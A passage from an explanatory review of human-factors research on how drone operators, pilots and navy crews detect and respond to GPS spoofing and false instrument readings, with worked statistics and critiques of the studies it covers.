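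A participant who decided the drone was under attack took control of it and sent it home, which would be harder with a real drone whose satellite position was unreliable.

### How often participants were right

Across all the participants, the experiment included 288 real attacks and 252 false warnings.

| | Judged an attack | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 78% | 22% |
| False warning | 16% | 84% |

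Participants missed about one attack in five and believed about one false warning in six. The paper calls a missed attack a false positive, though the usual term is false negative.

In 65 percent of the 72 sessions, participants judged at least 80 percent of the warnings correctly. Each session had only six or nine warnings, so this meant at most one mistake. Participants made no mistakes in 23 sessions. If every participant had the same 81 percent chance of judging each warning correctly, only about 15 sessions would have been perfect, so some participants were probably better at the task than others.

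Twelve of the 36 participants lost at least one drone to an attack within 36 minutes of testing. The paper gives this as 17 percent of participants, but it is a third. The 17 percent figure would be right for 12 out of 72 sessions. The difference matters to anyone choosing operators.

Participants with more video game experience judged the warnings more accurately. Seven of the twelve who lost drones had no such experience. Only two participants played every day, and neither made a mistake. Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, also found that gamers performed better than non-gamers. Aviators and gamers performed about equally well, so flight training may not be the only useful preparation for this work.

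### Time, workload and landmarks

Participants who spent longer checking warnings tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.375, so differences in time accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues concluded that early detection was better. But an ambiguous scene can both take longer to check and cause more mistakes, so the correlation is poor evidence that operators would improve by deciding faster.

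Increasing the number of drones from three to six did not significantly change how accurately participants judged the warnings. But it did affect their steering, and average damage from hazards rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale. Participants may have kept up with the warnings by paying less attention to the hazards. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on accuracy, because each participant judged only six or nine warnings in a session.

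Stutts did find that task load affected how accurately operators responded to cyber events. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Stutts varied whether operators took an active part in control or only supervised, and the number of drones may matter less than what the operator has to do with them.

The Duke participants' main job, counting intersections, seemed to compete with the checks. Those who spent more time counting judged fewer warnings correctly, with a correlation of −0.275. Checking warnings had no measurable effect on counting accuracy. The counting results also suggested that participants may have begun to tire after a single 18-minute session, which is a concern for operators who work much longer shifts.

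In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, a follow-up paper, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues examine what participants looked at in 641 comparisons of video and map.

| What participants compared | Share of comparisons | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Buildings and other landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Road patterns had the lowest error rate, but the gap of about five percentage points could be due to chance, since only about 150 of the comparisons used terrain and 110 used landmarks. Participants also chose what to compare, and they may have used roads mostly where the location was easy to identify anyway.

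The original paper suggested that teaching operators better search strategies would improve their accuracy. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, looked for such strategies using hidden Markov models, which infer the unobserved stages of a task from the recorded sequence of an operator's actions. They found two dominant strategies, but no significant difference in accuracy between them. Training might still help in other ways, but this result gives no reason to teach one of those strategies over the other.

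Zhu later developed a way to measure how much two such models differ (*Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models*, 2021). Designers could use it to find out whether a new display changes how operators work, which accuracy scores alone may not show.

### When most warnings are false

In the Duke experiment, 53 percent of the warnings were real. In ordinary use, the share would probably be much lower, because attacks are rare. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 warnings if operators still recognised 78 percent of real attacks and believed 16 percent of false warnings.

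| Share of warnings that are real | Real attacks judged attacks | False warnings judged attacks | Chance that a verdict of "attacked" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 413 | 75 | 85% |
| 5% | 39 | 152 | 20% |
| 1% | 8 | 158 | 5% |

The operator's skill is the same in every row. The verdict becomes less reliable because there are more false warnings to misjudge. In terms of odds,

odds after the verdict = odds before × (0.78 / 0.16)

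so a verdict of "attacked" multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 4.9. When 5 percent of warnings are real, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 4.9 to 19, which is a probability of about 20 percent.

When an operator judges a warning harmless, that judgment is more reliable if attacks are rare. It is wrong about 23 percent of the time when 53 percent of warnings are real, but only 1.4 percent of the time when 5 percent are real.

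The operator's check can still be useful when most warnings are false. The detector in the earlier example raises about ten false alarms for each true one. If the drone landed only when the operator confirmed the attack, unnecessary landings would fall from about ten to one or two for each true alarm, but the operator would dismiss the real attack 22 percent of the time. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with an unnecessary landing.

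A second operator could reduce the false verdicts further. If 5 percent of warnings were real and the two operators' mistakes were independent, about 56 percent of the warnings they both judged real would be real. But if the drone landed only when both agreed, they would catch only 61 percent of attacks. Their mistakes would probably not be independent, since a scene that confuses one person may well confuse the other.

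All these figures depend on the two rates staying constant. Operators who see a hundred false warnings for every real one may become less willing to believe any warning, which would reduce false verdicts but increase misses. They might also stop checking carefully. An experiment in which half the warnings are real cannot measure either effect.

### Attacks without a warning

The simulator in the Duke experiment announced every attack, so participants did not have to notice one themselves. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out people's known difficulty with staying alert and noticing changes on a screen. The 78 percent therefore measures how well people investigate a suspicion after the system raises it.

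The attacks were also large. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, 30 degrees off its original course, while the map shows it still on that course. It gets about 5 metres farther from its reported position every second, so the error is about 50 to 100 metres when the warning appears 10 to 20 seconds later. The slow drift of 0.18 metres per second in the earlier example took five minutes to produce an error of that size.

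Comparing video with a map has an advantage against slow attacks because, unlike an innovation test, it can expose the whole accumulated error. If an operator can place the video on the map to within 20 metres, a drift of 0.18 metres per second becomes detectable after about two minutes. But a slow attack may never trigger the warning that would prompt the operator to compare them.

Duke University says the simulator can run stealthy attacks and add noise and delay to the video, but the 2018 experiment used none of these. The simulated landscape had roads, buildings and coastlines, so the results do not show how well people would do over open water, forest or desert. The participants were not trained military operators, who might do better.

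The video in the experiment was always genuine, so the results do not cover malware that also falsifies the video. Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, also altered the navigation data and left the view outside the simulated aircraft unchanged.

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues had 32 US Air Force officers supervise a ground robot in eight simulated missions. An automated aid called the Sentinel could alert the officers to a cyber-attack, but in some missions it gave no warning of a real attack, and in others it raised a false alert.

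When the Sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues classed 17.2 percent of these responses as less desirable and 21.9 percent as over-reliance on the system. If the two groups do not overlap, about 39 percent of the responses were poor. When the alert was false, 95.3 percent of responses were highly desirable.

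These results suggest that officers handled false alerts much better than missing alerts. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses in each situation, or two missions per officer, so they are fairly rough. They measure the quality of officers' decisions, so they are not directly comparable with Duke's 78 and 84 percent, which measure whether a verdict was correct.

The officers' suspicion rose when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when an alert occurred alone. Gay, Horowitz and Kim add in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* that an alert could still prompt an operator to search more widely for information, which might then lead to suspicion. A warning ought to work this way, by leading the operator to look for evidence instead of just believing the alert.

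Greater suspicion was associated with worse joint performance by the officer and the Sentinel. Attacks without an alert are harder to deal with, which could explain both the suspicion and the poor decisions, so this result doesn't show that operators should be less suspicious.

Later projects examine what operators do after they suspect an attack. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a University of Virginia experiment in which pilots chose how to recover a simulated drone, weighing the quality of each solution against the mission time it would take. The team wanted to test whether a pilot with a Sentinel chooses better than either alone. University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* includes a project, starting in 2025, to design displays that help ground vehicle operators respond quickly to attacks on the vehicles' perception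 without overloading the operators.

### Letting software schedule the checks

If a slow attack triggers no warning, the operator can still detect it by checking the drone's position at regular intervals. But nobody can watch six video feeds constantly, so the Duke group developed software to decide when a check would be most useful.

Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, treat the problem as a game on a map divided into squares. Suppose the drone moves one square north each turn, and the attacker can secretly push it one square to the left or right as it goes. After one turn the drone could be in any of three squares. After *n* turns, the number of squares it could be in is

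2*n* + 1

or 13 after six turns. A successful check shows the operator which square the drone is really in, so the number falls back to one. A failed check leaves the uncertainty as it was.

The software must plan the drone's route without knowing what the attacker does. An ordinary game-solving program would let the plan depend on the attacker's hidden moves. Elfar and colleagues prevent this by having the drone in their model make all its moves up to the next check before the attacker makes any.

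In the follow-up paper, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues used this model to plan the drone's route and the timing of the checks. They first asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of places looked, then trained a model to predict those ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks. The planning software favours routes on which an attacked drone would end up somewhere that looks clearly different from its reported position.

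The team tested the planner on a map of 10 by 10 squares. The longer the drone flew without a check, the less likely the operator was to judge its position correctly, because the attacker had more places to push it. But waiting let the drone get closer to its target before the operator had to act. A check after six moves was a good compromise. The plan needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack.

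That many checks could cause trouble if operators believed false positions as often as the Duke participants believed false warnings. With a 16 percent error rate, five independent checks on a drone that is not under attack would produce at least one false verdict about 58 percent of the time. The real figure could well be lower, since an operator doing a routine check has had no warning that something is wrong. Requiring a second check before abandoning the mission would still be sensible.

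The planner also does not account for the operator's skill or workload, and it assumes that repeating a check does not change the chance of success. An operator who has just failed to recognise a stretch of forest may not do any better on the second attempt.

The attacks that Elfar and colleagues call stealthy are also less subtle than that word suggests. An attacker who pushes the drone one square sideways for every square it moves forward sends it 45 degrees off course. The planner therefore shows how to schedule checks against an error that grows over time, but not how well operators would recognise an error of 10 or 20 metres.

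Finally, the team tested whether the planner's safer routes made false positions easier for people to recognise. Participants saw pictures of the target and of two other places where an attacked drone might end up, one reachable only on the shortest route and the other only on the safest. They chose the place they were less likely to confuse with the target. One group found the places on the safest route easier to distinguish from the target. The other group showed no clear preference and said they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

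## How pilots and ship crews respond to false instruments

Unlike the Duke participants, pilots and ship crews may have to notice a false reading without being warned, while they are flying or steering. But they have professional training, several instruments that work in different ways, and often a view outside, all of which a remote operator may lack. If they have trouble with false readings, someone supervising a drone through a single telemetry link probably will too. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot about to land has seconds to decide, while the operator of a hovering drone may have minutes.

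To respond well, a crew has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act safely. A crew can do one of these without managing the others. For example, a pilot who abandons a landing because of a false alarm has acted safely without working out what was wrong. Another pilot may correctly suspect a false signal but still have no safe way to respond.

### False alarms in an airliner

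In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator at the University of Oxford. All were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. Each flew alone, while the experimenter pressed buttons on request and played the air traffic controller. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about half an hour, with a different attack on each. The pilots knew the study concerned cyber-attacks, but not which systems the team would attack or when.

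One attack targeted the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. The system gets the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter, which times the reflection of radio waves from the ground, so false reflections can make the ground seem to rise. The attack triggered the alarm about 500 feet above the ground, just before landing.

Twenty of the 30 pilots aborted the landing and climbed away. They described this as automatic, because procedure normally requires it. Their lowest altitude averaged 404 feet, so at a normal rate of descent they responded in less than ten seconds. The other ten landed. Seven of them had recognised the alarm as false, and five said that good weather let them ignore it. Procedure allows crews to ignore the alarm below 1,000 feet if they are certain of their position.

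When the alarm sounded again on the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots switched the system off, 8 landed with it on, and 1 climbed away again and switched it off before the third attempt. These pilots were sure of their position, and the land around the airport was fairly flat. In mountains, switching off the system could remove the only warning of a real hazard.

The simulated alarm was probably easier to dismiss than a real attack would be, because the radio altimeter's display still showed the correct height and pilots could check the alarm against it.

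Another attack created false aircraft in the collision avoidance system. This system exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft, shows their positions on a display, and orders the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Pilots must follow these orders within seconds. The team tried to trigger ten alerts on each flight, and all but one of the pilots followed every order while the system was fully on.

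Eventually 26 of the 30 pilots reduced the system's alerting. Fifteen kept the traffic display but stopped the orders, after receiving 4.5 of them on average, and 11 turned the system off. Of the four who left it fully on, three thought reducing the alerts was too risky, and one did not know the simulator offered the option.

Most pilots worked out that the other aircraft did not exist. Air traffic control could not see them, they moved strangely, and pilots who normally receive at most one avoidance order a year were getting several in half an hour. But the pilots still had no clearly safe response, because following the orders meant steep climbs and descents that might bring them close to real traffic, and switching off the collision avoidance system removed protection against a real collision. Smith and colleagues cite a 2006 collision in Brazil that happened partly because a failing transponder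 did not relay collision avoidance messages.

The pilots also had no checklist for false collision alerts. Twenty-two continued on their route, six changed course or altitude to avoid the false traffic, and two returned to the airport they had left. Twenty-eight thought the attack made the flight less safe, compared with 14 for the terrain alarm.

### A false landing path with no alarm

The remaining attack was on the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, usually at an angle of 3 degrees. The false signal led to a point 2.05 kilometres farther along. At any given place on the approach, it put the aircraft too high by

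2,050 × tan 3° ≈ 107 metres

or about 350 feet. The angle was normal, so the rate of descent was normal too, and no alarm sounded.

Twenty-six pilots aborted the first landing, at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. The other four saw that they were too high, corrected the descent and landed.

Many pilots said everything had seemed fine until they saw the lights beside the runway. These lights show two red and two white when an aircraft is on the correct path, and four white when it is too high. The team had expected the pilots to come out of the cloud at about 1,000 feet, so the average pilot probably aborted soon after the runway came into view. In thick fog the pilots would have noticed later, if at all. Several pointed out that a false path ending short of the runway would be much more dangerous than one ending too far along it.

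The 26 pilots then had to choose another way to land.

| Next approach | Pilots | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Area navigation | 9 | GPS |
| Localizer only | 8 | The landing system's left–right guidance |
| Visual | 6 | The view outside |
| Radar approach | 2 | Directions from air traffic control |
| Radio beacon | 1 | A separate transmitter on the ground |

The eight pilots who kept using the left–right guidance thought they had traced the fault to the glideslope. Eleven others could not identify the problem precisely, so they stopped using the landing system entirely and switched to GPS or radar. Both choices were safe because the attack affected only the glideslope. A better-equipped attacker could anticipate the switch and falsify GPS as well, in which case the nine pilots who switched to GPS would still have been following a false signal.

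All the pilots completed the flights without a major incident. But an attacker who only wants to cause disruption may succeed even when every crew responds correctly. A missed approach in a Boeing 737 burns about 127 kilograms more fuel than a landing, and the UK's aviation regulator estimates that a diversion costs £10,000 to £80,000.

The conditions could have made the pilots perform better or worse than they would on a real flight. They expected some kind of attack, which probably made them more alert, and Smith and colleagues describe their reactions as a best case. But they had no second pilot to share the work, and the controls were generic rather than those of an Airbus. Eight pilots felt heavily limited by the set-up and 18 somewhat limited. In an earlier simulator study that the paper describes, crews noticed most, but not all, of the attacks on their navigation and flight management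 systems.

Twenty-eight of the 30 thought simulator training for such attacks would be valuable, although some warned that it could teach pilots to distrust systems that usually work. French and Israeli aviation authorities later ran an experiment with ASL Airlines France to examine whether pilots need cybersecurity training, according to a report from DGAC, the French authority.

### Student pilots who suspected a broken instrument

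At Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, Taylor and three co-authors had thirty student pilots each make three flights in a simulated Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. No alarm sounded, and no controller was available to help. On the first flight, false distance and course readings led towards the wrong airport. On the second, an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the displayed speed was too high and the course led to the runway parallel to the correct one. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero shortly after take-off.

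The students took 46.7 seconds on average to react to the anomaly. A light aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time. All 30 appeared to suspect at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, so the average is not a measure of how long they took to recognise an attack.

It was reasonable to guess that the instrument had failed, because instrument failures are much more common than attacks. That guess can also lead to the right first step, which is to compare the suspect instrument with others. But a pilot who thinks only one display has failed may keep trusting another that uses the same false satellite position.

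Some students acted on the false readings. A pilot who sees a falsely high speed may slow down until the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A pilot who sees the speed reading drop may dive to regain speed the aircraft never lost. The study's dangerous outcomes included both, along with approaches that were too low. These pilots made the same mistake as the drone's controller in the earlier example, which descended to correct a climb that was not happening.

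The more experienced students responded slightly faster on average.

| Group | Students | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | 7 | 52.3 seconds |
| Private licence | 14 | 46.9 seconds |
| Commercial licence or instructor | 9 | 42.0 seconds |

The paper reports that experience had a significant effect on response time, but its test does not support this. It gives a test value of 221.90 and a critical value, the level that a significant result must exceed, of 7.71. For three groups with 30 people in all, the critical value should be about 3.35. A value of 7.71 fits a comparison of two groups with six numbers in all. Comparing the labels 1, 2 and 3 for the levels of experience with the three average times gives exactly 221.90. The test therefore seems to have compared the average times with the group labels, which would show only that the mean of the times, 47, is much larger than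 the mean of the labels, 2. Experience may still affect response time.

A separate test found that the less experienced students had more failures and dangerous outcomes, which may be a real difference. The more experienced students were also more likely to use the radio when unsure, which in a real flight could alert a controller with radar.

In the simulator, the team could not falsify the map on one of the two main displays, so on the first flight a student could find the error by comparing the screens. This probably made the attack easier to notice than a complete one. A real aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure, not satellite signals, so GPS spoofing alone would not produce the false airspeeds on the other two flights. Those flights are therefore better evidence about false instruments in general than about spoofing.

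The study also looked for signs of biased thinking, such as a pilot seeking only evidence that fitted a first guess. One analyst judged from the students' behaviour whether each sign was present. Nobody had tested whether this method measured bias reliably, and the study treats the results only as a source of ideas for later research. Some students also took risks they would probably have avoided in a real aircraft.

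### How much a warning helps

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested whether a warning from air traffic control would help pilots under attack. They told participants that the experiment was about cockpit design, so these pilots, unlike those in Oxford, had no reason to expect an attack.

The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand, using a radio beacon on the ground. A needle in the cockpit points to the beacon and swings 180 degrees when the aircraft passes over it. The pilots were supposed to turn left 3.8 nautical miles (about 7 kilometres) before the beacon. In the attack, the needle swung when the aircraft was still 8 nautical miles from the beacon, as if it had already passed over. A pilot who trusted the needle would think the turn was overdue and make it immediately, more than 4 nautical miles early.

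Only one of the two groups experienced this attack. Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, the controller said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" that might have compromised its systems, and that security rules allowed no further radio contact. The controller did not say which system to suspect. The table shows how many of the 21 pilots turned at the right time.

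| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No attack | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Without a warning, six of the ten pilots under attack turned too early. A true warning was associated with three more correct turns, and a false warning with three fewer. These differences cancelled out, so 15 of the 21 pilots turned correctly with or without the warning. Neither difference was statistically significant, as might be expected with such small groups.

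If the rates were accurate, they would show how often warnings have to be true to be useful. A true warning raises the share of correct turns by 30 percentage points, and a false one lowers it by about 27. If *s* is the share of warnings that are true, warnings do more good than harm when

30*s* > 27(1 − *s*)

which means that *s* must be above about 47 percent. In ordinary use most warnings would probably be false, so a warning as vague as this one could cause more wrong turns than it prevents. The threshold is very uncertain, because one pilot more or less changes a rate by about ten points. It also treats all wrong turns as equally harmful. The pilots said that they would have liked to know which parts of the aircraft were affected, and a warning with that information might do better.

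False warnings also took the pilots' attention away from flying. Gontar and colleagues tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds after the attack began or would have begun. With neither an attack nor a warning, the pilots spent about 60 percent of the measured time looking at the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. This fell to 39 percent with a false warning and 35 percent with an attack but no warning. A pilot who is busy diagnosing a problem may therefore be slower to notice the aircraft losing height or speed.

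The pilots' own ratings of their workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, followed a similar pattern.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 42 | 49 |
| No attack | 37 | 24 |

The attack was hardest to deal with when the pilots had no explanation for it. According to Gontar and colleagues, the pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when trying to solve the problem. Like the students in Florida, more than half of those who received no warning settled on a familiar explanation, thinking they had flown past the beacon.

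The team assigned pilots at random without balancing the groups for experience, so the pilots under attack had flown about 6,100 hours on average and the others about 950. The attack group made more mistakes despite its greater experience, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the attack's effect. Pilots in that group also saw the needle swing on two flights and may have learned from the first.

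### Navy crews with a false position

On a ship, several people share the navigation and can check each other. Castro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, a thesis at the Portuguese naval academy, tested six navy teams (42 people). Each team steered a simulated ship along a planned route, first with normal satellite navigation, then with a false position 600 metres west of the true one, and finally with the signal jammed.

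Five of the six teams noticed the false position within three minutes, the usual interval between their navigation reports. Three of these noticed it at once, and two gave the false position in one report before noticing. The sixth team took nine minutes and reported false positions throughout that part of the route.

Visual fixes gave the teams a good independent check on the ship's position. To take one, a crew member measures the compass direction of a landmark, and the team draws a line on the chart from the landmark in the opposite direction. The ship is where this line crosses a line drawn the same way from a second landmark. If a lighthouse is 2 kilometres due north of the ship but the electronic chart shows the ship 600 metres too far west, the lighthouse should appear about 17 degrees east of north according to the chart. The compass shows it due north, and a 17-degree difference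 is easy to see. If the false position were only 20 metres out, the difference would be about half a degree, which is easy to mistake for a compass-reading error. The teams' quick detection is therefore little evidence of how well crews would detect slow attacks.

The simulated equipment also sounded alarms, some of which indicated possible causes, such as a satellite reception error. The people operating the electronic chart reported only that the position was wrong and did not pass on the alarms. Five of the six did not use the alarms to look for the cause.

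After noticing the error, almost all the teams stopped trusting the satellite position on the chart. But several kept using other information that depended on it, including the ship's calculated drift and the AIS data on nearby ships, even though every team correctly identified AIS in a questionnaire as a system that uses satellite navigation. Castro suggests that the crews may have been too absorbed in the task to apply what they knew, or may have acted out of habit.

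Some teams made the opposite mistake and began to distrust working equipment also, including the radar. A few assumed the chart operator had made an error. In two teams, the navigator had no reliable second source to confirm what he saw outside, and the resulting confusion put the ship more than 200 yards off its route.

A team's routine could also hide the problem. In a trial before the main experiment, one of three groups of naval cadets never detected the false position. That group completed the most full rounds of navigation reports, because the cadet at the electronic chart kept reading out positions as usual. A supervisor judging the groups by how smoothly they worked might have ranked this one first, although it strayed farthest from its route.

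During the attacks, the main teams were on average 60 to 80 percent farther from their routes than before, although the distances were mostly small. No ship came close to colliding or running aground. Three teams stayed as close to the route as before, or closer. The two best teams kept taking visual fixes on the electronic chart throughout, while the others took fewer, stopped, or had taken hardly any to begin with.

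The same two teams had completed a full training programme two months earlier, while the average time since training for all six teams was more than two and a half years. Castro concludes that recent training helps. That is plausible, but with only six teams and so many measurements, some measurements would distinguish the two best teams by chance. The teams also came from different types of ship, and all were missing some members. The case for visual fixes is stronger because they do not depend on satellite signals.

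Portuguese navy procedures are designed to work without satellite navigation, but at the time they included no instructions for crews that suspected jamming or spoofing. The crews had to improvise, as the airline pilots did with false collision alerts.

### An airliner near Larnaca and a ship off Jeddah

Crews can overlook a silent failure even without an attacker. Smith and colleagues describe a Delta Air Lines aircraft that took off in March 2011 with its transponder not working. Nobody noticed for ten minutes, and in that time the aircraft flew close to three others.

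A false alarm is harder to overlook. On a clear day in 2019, an A320 was about to land at Larnaca in Cyprus when its crew received a warning that the ground was dangerously close. The aircraft was much higher than its GPS data indicated. The pilot, who did not know the warning was false, climbed to 8,000 feet and made a second approach without trouble. The Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA) recounts the incident in a review of Katherine Dunn's 2026 book *Little Blue Dot*.

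The pilot responded in the same way as the 20 pilots in Oxford who aborted their first landing, and his response was safe even though he had not identified the cause. The false data came through a different sensor, however. The Oxford attack imitated the reflections that a radio altimeter measures, but newer terrain warning systems also compare the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the ground. A false GPS position can therefore trigger a terrain alarm while the radio altimeter works normally.

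The review lists Larnaca among cases of jammed or spoofed GPS but does not specify which occurred there. It cites no accident investigation, so deliberate spoofing is a reasonable suspicion but not an established cause. It also does not mention an attack aimed at this aircraft, which may have flown into military interference meant for other targets.

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in May 2025. RNTF, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, writes that people have attributed this and other groundings, collisions and fires at sea to GPS spoofing. Its post cites an earlier article, not the findings of an accident investigation.

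The ship's records contain a latitude that matches the false tracks near Port Sudan, which is good evidence that the ship reported false positions but does not establish why it ran aground. Spoofing caused the grounding only if the crew or the autopilot steered by the false position and the crew did not correct the course in time. A steering failure, an outdated chart or a misjudged turn can also cause a ship to run aground, even while its satellite position is false.

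In the Portuguese experiment, all six ships had false positions, but none ran aground. The crews differed mainly in how soon they noticed the error and what they navigated by instead. To find out which of these went wrong on the *MSC Antonia*, investigators would need to know what the crew could see outside and on the radar, when anyone first doubted the position, and what course the ship was steering at that moment. Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores radar images and conversations on the bridge, so much of that evidence may exist.

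## Why people accept false displays, and what helps them notice

The Portuguese navy teams knew that AIS depends on satellite navigation, yet several kept relying on AIS after they had rejected the satellite position. Since they didn't lack the knowledge, the more likely causes are habits of trust, limited attention and the way instruments present their data. A remedy for one of these may not help with another.

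### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence. In a review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey report that it causes errors of commission and omission. People make commission errors when they act on false output, like the student pilots who slowed down because the displayed speed was too high. They make omission errors when they do nothing because the automation gave no alert. Both experts and beginners show the bias. It can also affect teams, so a second officer looking at the same display may repeat the first one's mistake.

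Trusting the display is often sensible. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully. Suppose officers compare the electronic chart with a hand-plotted position 10,000 times, and the chart is wrong once while the hand plot is wrong 100 times. When the two disagree, the hand plot is wrong about 100 times out of 101, so an officer who always trusts the chart will rarely be wrong.

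Suppose the ship enters a region where spoofing makes the chart wrong 1,000 times in 10,000. The chart is then wrong in about ten of every eleven disagreements, so the same habit is nearly always a mistake, although the display may look no different. Interference does vary widely by region. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports a survey by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation in which over 80 percent of respondents who had been in the Persian Gulf had experienced interference with GNSS or AIS there. Only about 2 percent of all respondents reported any in British and American waters.

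### Attention when problems are rare

Researchers use "complacency" to mean failing to monitor a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. Checking a reliable display almost never reveals a problem, while neglecting a manual task has immediate consequences. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Parasuraman and Riley also list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring.

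In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how people respond when an aid fails for the first time after repeatedly working correctly. They compared wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, with missing advice, which exposes complacency. An operator's first real attack would probably also follow a long run of correct displays. But participants in the Duke and Oxford experiments expected attacks, so those experiments probably understate how easily people miss a rare one.

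Alertness can also decline during a long watch. The Duke and Oxford sessions were too short to provide much evidence about an operator in the fourth hour of an uneventful shift.

### Settling on a first explanation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an explanation one already holds. The pilots in the Florida and Munich experiments often started with a familiar explanation, but that alone is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because the bias requires people to neglect contrary evidence afterwards.

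The first explanation people settle on influences what they check next. Suppose the radar and the satellite position disagree, and an officer suspects the radar. The officer checks a second satellite receiver, finds that it agrees with the first, and concludes that the radar is faulty. But the same false signal could have reached both receivers, in which case they would agree even if the radar was right. A compass bearing on a lighthouse would be a better check, because it would fit either the radar or the satellite position, but not both.

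*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), warns that stress can lead crews to focus on a technical problem and lose sight of the wider situation. It therefore repeats aviation's usual priorities: fly the aircraft, then navigate, then communicate. The eye-tracking at Munich supports the warning.

### Workload

The Royal Institute of Navigation also asked mariners how interference affected their workload. Of the 245 who answered, 25 percent reported little or no effect, 42 percent a moderate effect and nearly 33 percent a large one, according to The Navigator's *GNSS interference, workload and fatigue* (2026). Over 60 percent of the 241 who described their response had called for more people, for example to steer when the autopilot did not work properly or to help silence alarms. Calling for help may interrupt someone's rest, and some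 ships have nobody to spare; one respondent wrote that "extra crew cannot join the vessel in the middle of the ocean".

In a mariners' forum thread, *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, one contributor describes the radios, radars, satellite compass, AIS and autopilot all sounding alarms when the GPS signal disappears. Working out where each alarm comes from and how to stop it becomes a separate task. Another suggests that a bridge team in busy waters may already be using most of its capacity when this happens, giving 85 percent as an illustrative figure.

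These accounts mostly concern lost signals. Successful spoofing may trigger no alarm. The crew's ordinary workload then matters more, because it determines whether anyone has time for an unprompted check.

### Instruments that share a source

A crew may believe it is comparing independent instruments when all of them are showing data from the same satellite receiver. The Royal Institute of Navigation's announcement of its survey report, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), describes connections between GNSS receivers and radar, radios, speed logs, ship's clocks and satellite communications, many of which do not need GNSS for their main function. In the survey, 70 percent of respondents reported effects on the electronic chart, 51 percent on radar and 29 percent on voice and data radios, according to Shipping Telegraph.

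A sound procedure for comparing two readings can fail if both come from the same source without the user knowing. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from an association of tanker owners, recommends comparing the ship's satellite speed with its speed log, an instrument that normally measures speed through the water. If the log's display has switched to satellite speed, the two figures will agree even when they are wrong, and an officer who does the check correctly will be falsely reassured.

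### Alarms that people stop believing

People can also reject a system that works, which Lee and See call "disuse". They use "misuse" for relying on automation in conditions that violate its assumptions. In an Oxford study, false collision alerts led most pilots to something close to disuse.

An attacker could exploit this in two steps. Suppose a ship's detector sounds an alarm whenever the satellite and radar positions differ by more than 500 metres. The attacker creates a 600-metre difference for a minute and then stops. By the time an officer has taken a bearing, the satellite position is correct again and the alarm appears false. After ten such alarms in a night, the crew may mute the detector, and the attacker can begin the real diversion. The Oxford results make the first step plausible, but they do not show how often pilots would then miss a real threat.

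INTERTANKO warns that alarm fatigue may lead navigators to mute an alert and carry on as normal, and tells them to act on it instead of just acknowledging it. The advice is sound, but it gets harder to follow as alarms repeat. It would help if muting the sound left the comparison running, and if the system recorded the readings behind each alarm. Ten one-minute differences of 600 metres would look less like random error when seen together.

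### A position check on a ship's bridge

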